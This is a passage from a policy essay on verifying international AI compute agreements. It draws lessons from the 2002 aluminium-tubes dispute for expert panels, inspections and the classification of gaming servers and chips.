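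Scher and colleagues propose putting a body of specialists in charge of technical definitions. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the size limit for chip groups, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless a council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and either could veto the body's decisions.

The veto may be needed to get both countries to join, but it would let either one block a decision about its own chips. A partial remedy is for the panel to publish its measurements and reasons before the council decides. A government could still refuse to act on them, but it could not easily present its refusal as a technical judgment.

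In the 2002 tubes dispute, agencies with no expertise in centrifuges or rockets counted toward the majority, and some specialists had not read the other side's papers. This suggests that a panel on gaming servers should include people who know graphics and film rendering as well as AI training. All its members should work from the same file and give reasons for their votes.

Dissenters should write their own summaries, and every later paper that relies on the ruling should include them. A reader who sees that two chip designers expect a firmware lock to fail can plan for that failure, even if the majority thinks the lock will hold.

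The blogger Friedman raises a broader objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a criticism of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*. The plan proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 and, by his account, calls for declarations covering about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power. Friedman argues that countries would still have to trust the rules for classifying hardware, the standards of evidence and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right that no procedure can remove the need for trust, but it is easier to trust a panel to measure a card and publish its reasons than to accept a rival's word about what the card is for. The 99 percent figure also depends on how hardware is classified, so it means little until the parties agree whether gaming cards count.

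A country might also refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat refusal as a violation in itself, and they note that nuclear inspectors may presume it hides a more serious one. The tubes case is a reason for caution about that presumption, since Iraq's breach of sanctions did not show what the tubes were for. A country might keep inspectors out to hide forbidden training or to protect a company's designs. An agreement can penalize the refusal without assuming a reason for it.

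### Where the comparison with the tubes breaks down

An Iraqi machinist could make a tube into a rocket motor or a rotor for enriching uranium, but not both. The film studio, however, could render during the day and train a model at night without changing any hardware. If its 48 cards spent a quarter of their time training at the draft's assumed efficiency, they could reach the level requiring approval in about 29 days, and what the studio said about its main business would still be true.

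Proof of an ordinary use therefore settles much less for chips than it did for tubes. It can explain why somebody bought the hardware, but inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing month by month. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to find out, including security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, power measurements, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. They expect the technical methods to remain open to cheating until researchers make substantial progress. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, takes a similar view in a December 2026 post, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. He thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably require countries to shut data centers down, because the tools that would let them run safely are not ready.

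A classification can also become outdated. A tube's diameter stays the same after delivery, but an owner can install new firmware, connect servers that used to be separate or move them into one building. As AI methods improve, a given capability requires less computing, so Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to fall over time. They add that training methods that need less communication between machines could make consumer cards more useful for forbidden work. A ruling on a gaming server should therefore have an expiry date, and until then the owner should have to report changes to firmware or connections.

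Secrecy is also a greater obstacle for chips and servers than it was for the tubes. An inspector could measure a tube without learning anything of commercial value. A server may hold customers' data and an AI model worth billions of dollars, and a chip's design files are among its maker's most valuable property. Neither the United States nor China would readily show such files to the other's experts. To address the same problem with training data, the draft by Scher and colleagues would let inspectors view the data under supervision, keep a log of who saw what, and forbid inspectors to remove storage devices. Similar rules could cover design files, and the panel could publish its measurements and disagreements without the drawings. But outsiders could then check its reasoning less fully than the Senate committee could check the CIA's.

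*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute (2026)* compares chip registries with the IAEA's accounting for nuclear material but warns that each such analogy has significant limitations. One practical difference is the number of objects. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, not counting gaming cards. A panel could not examine them one at a time, as the agencies did the tubes. It would have to rule on product models and common server layouts, and inspectors would then check whether a particular machine matched one.

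The advice to declare hardware whatever its use still applies despite all these differences, and it matters even more for chips because their use can change so quickly. Shared tests and published dissents remain useful for the same reasons as in 2002. Comparing hardware with its ordinary use can still prevent a false accusation, but it cannot clear a machine permanently. Purchase records become weaker evidence as the hardware ages and its owner puts it to new uses.

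None of this helps with hardware that nobody has found. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can usually identify an unconcealed data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility with 100 fits in a 12-meter container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. The draft's limit is 16 H100-equivalents, so inspectors would mostly learn of doubtful servers from sales records, informants or the owners themselves.
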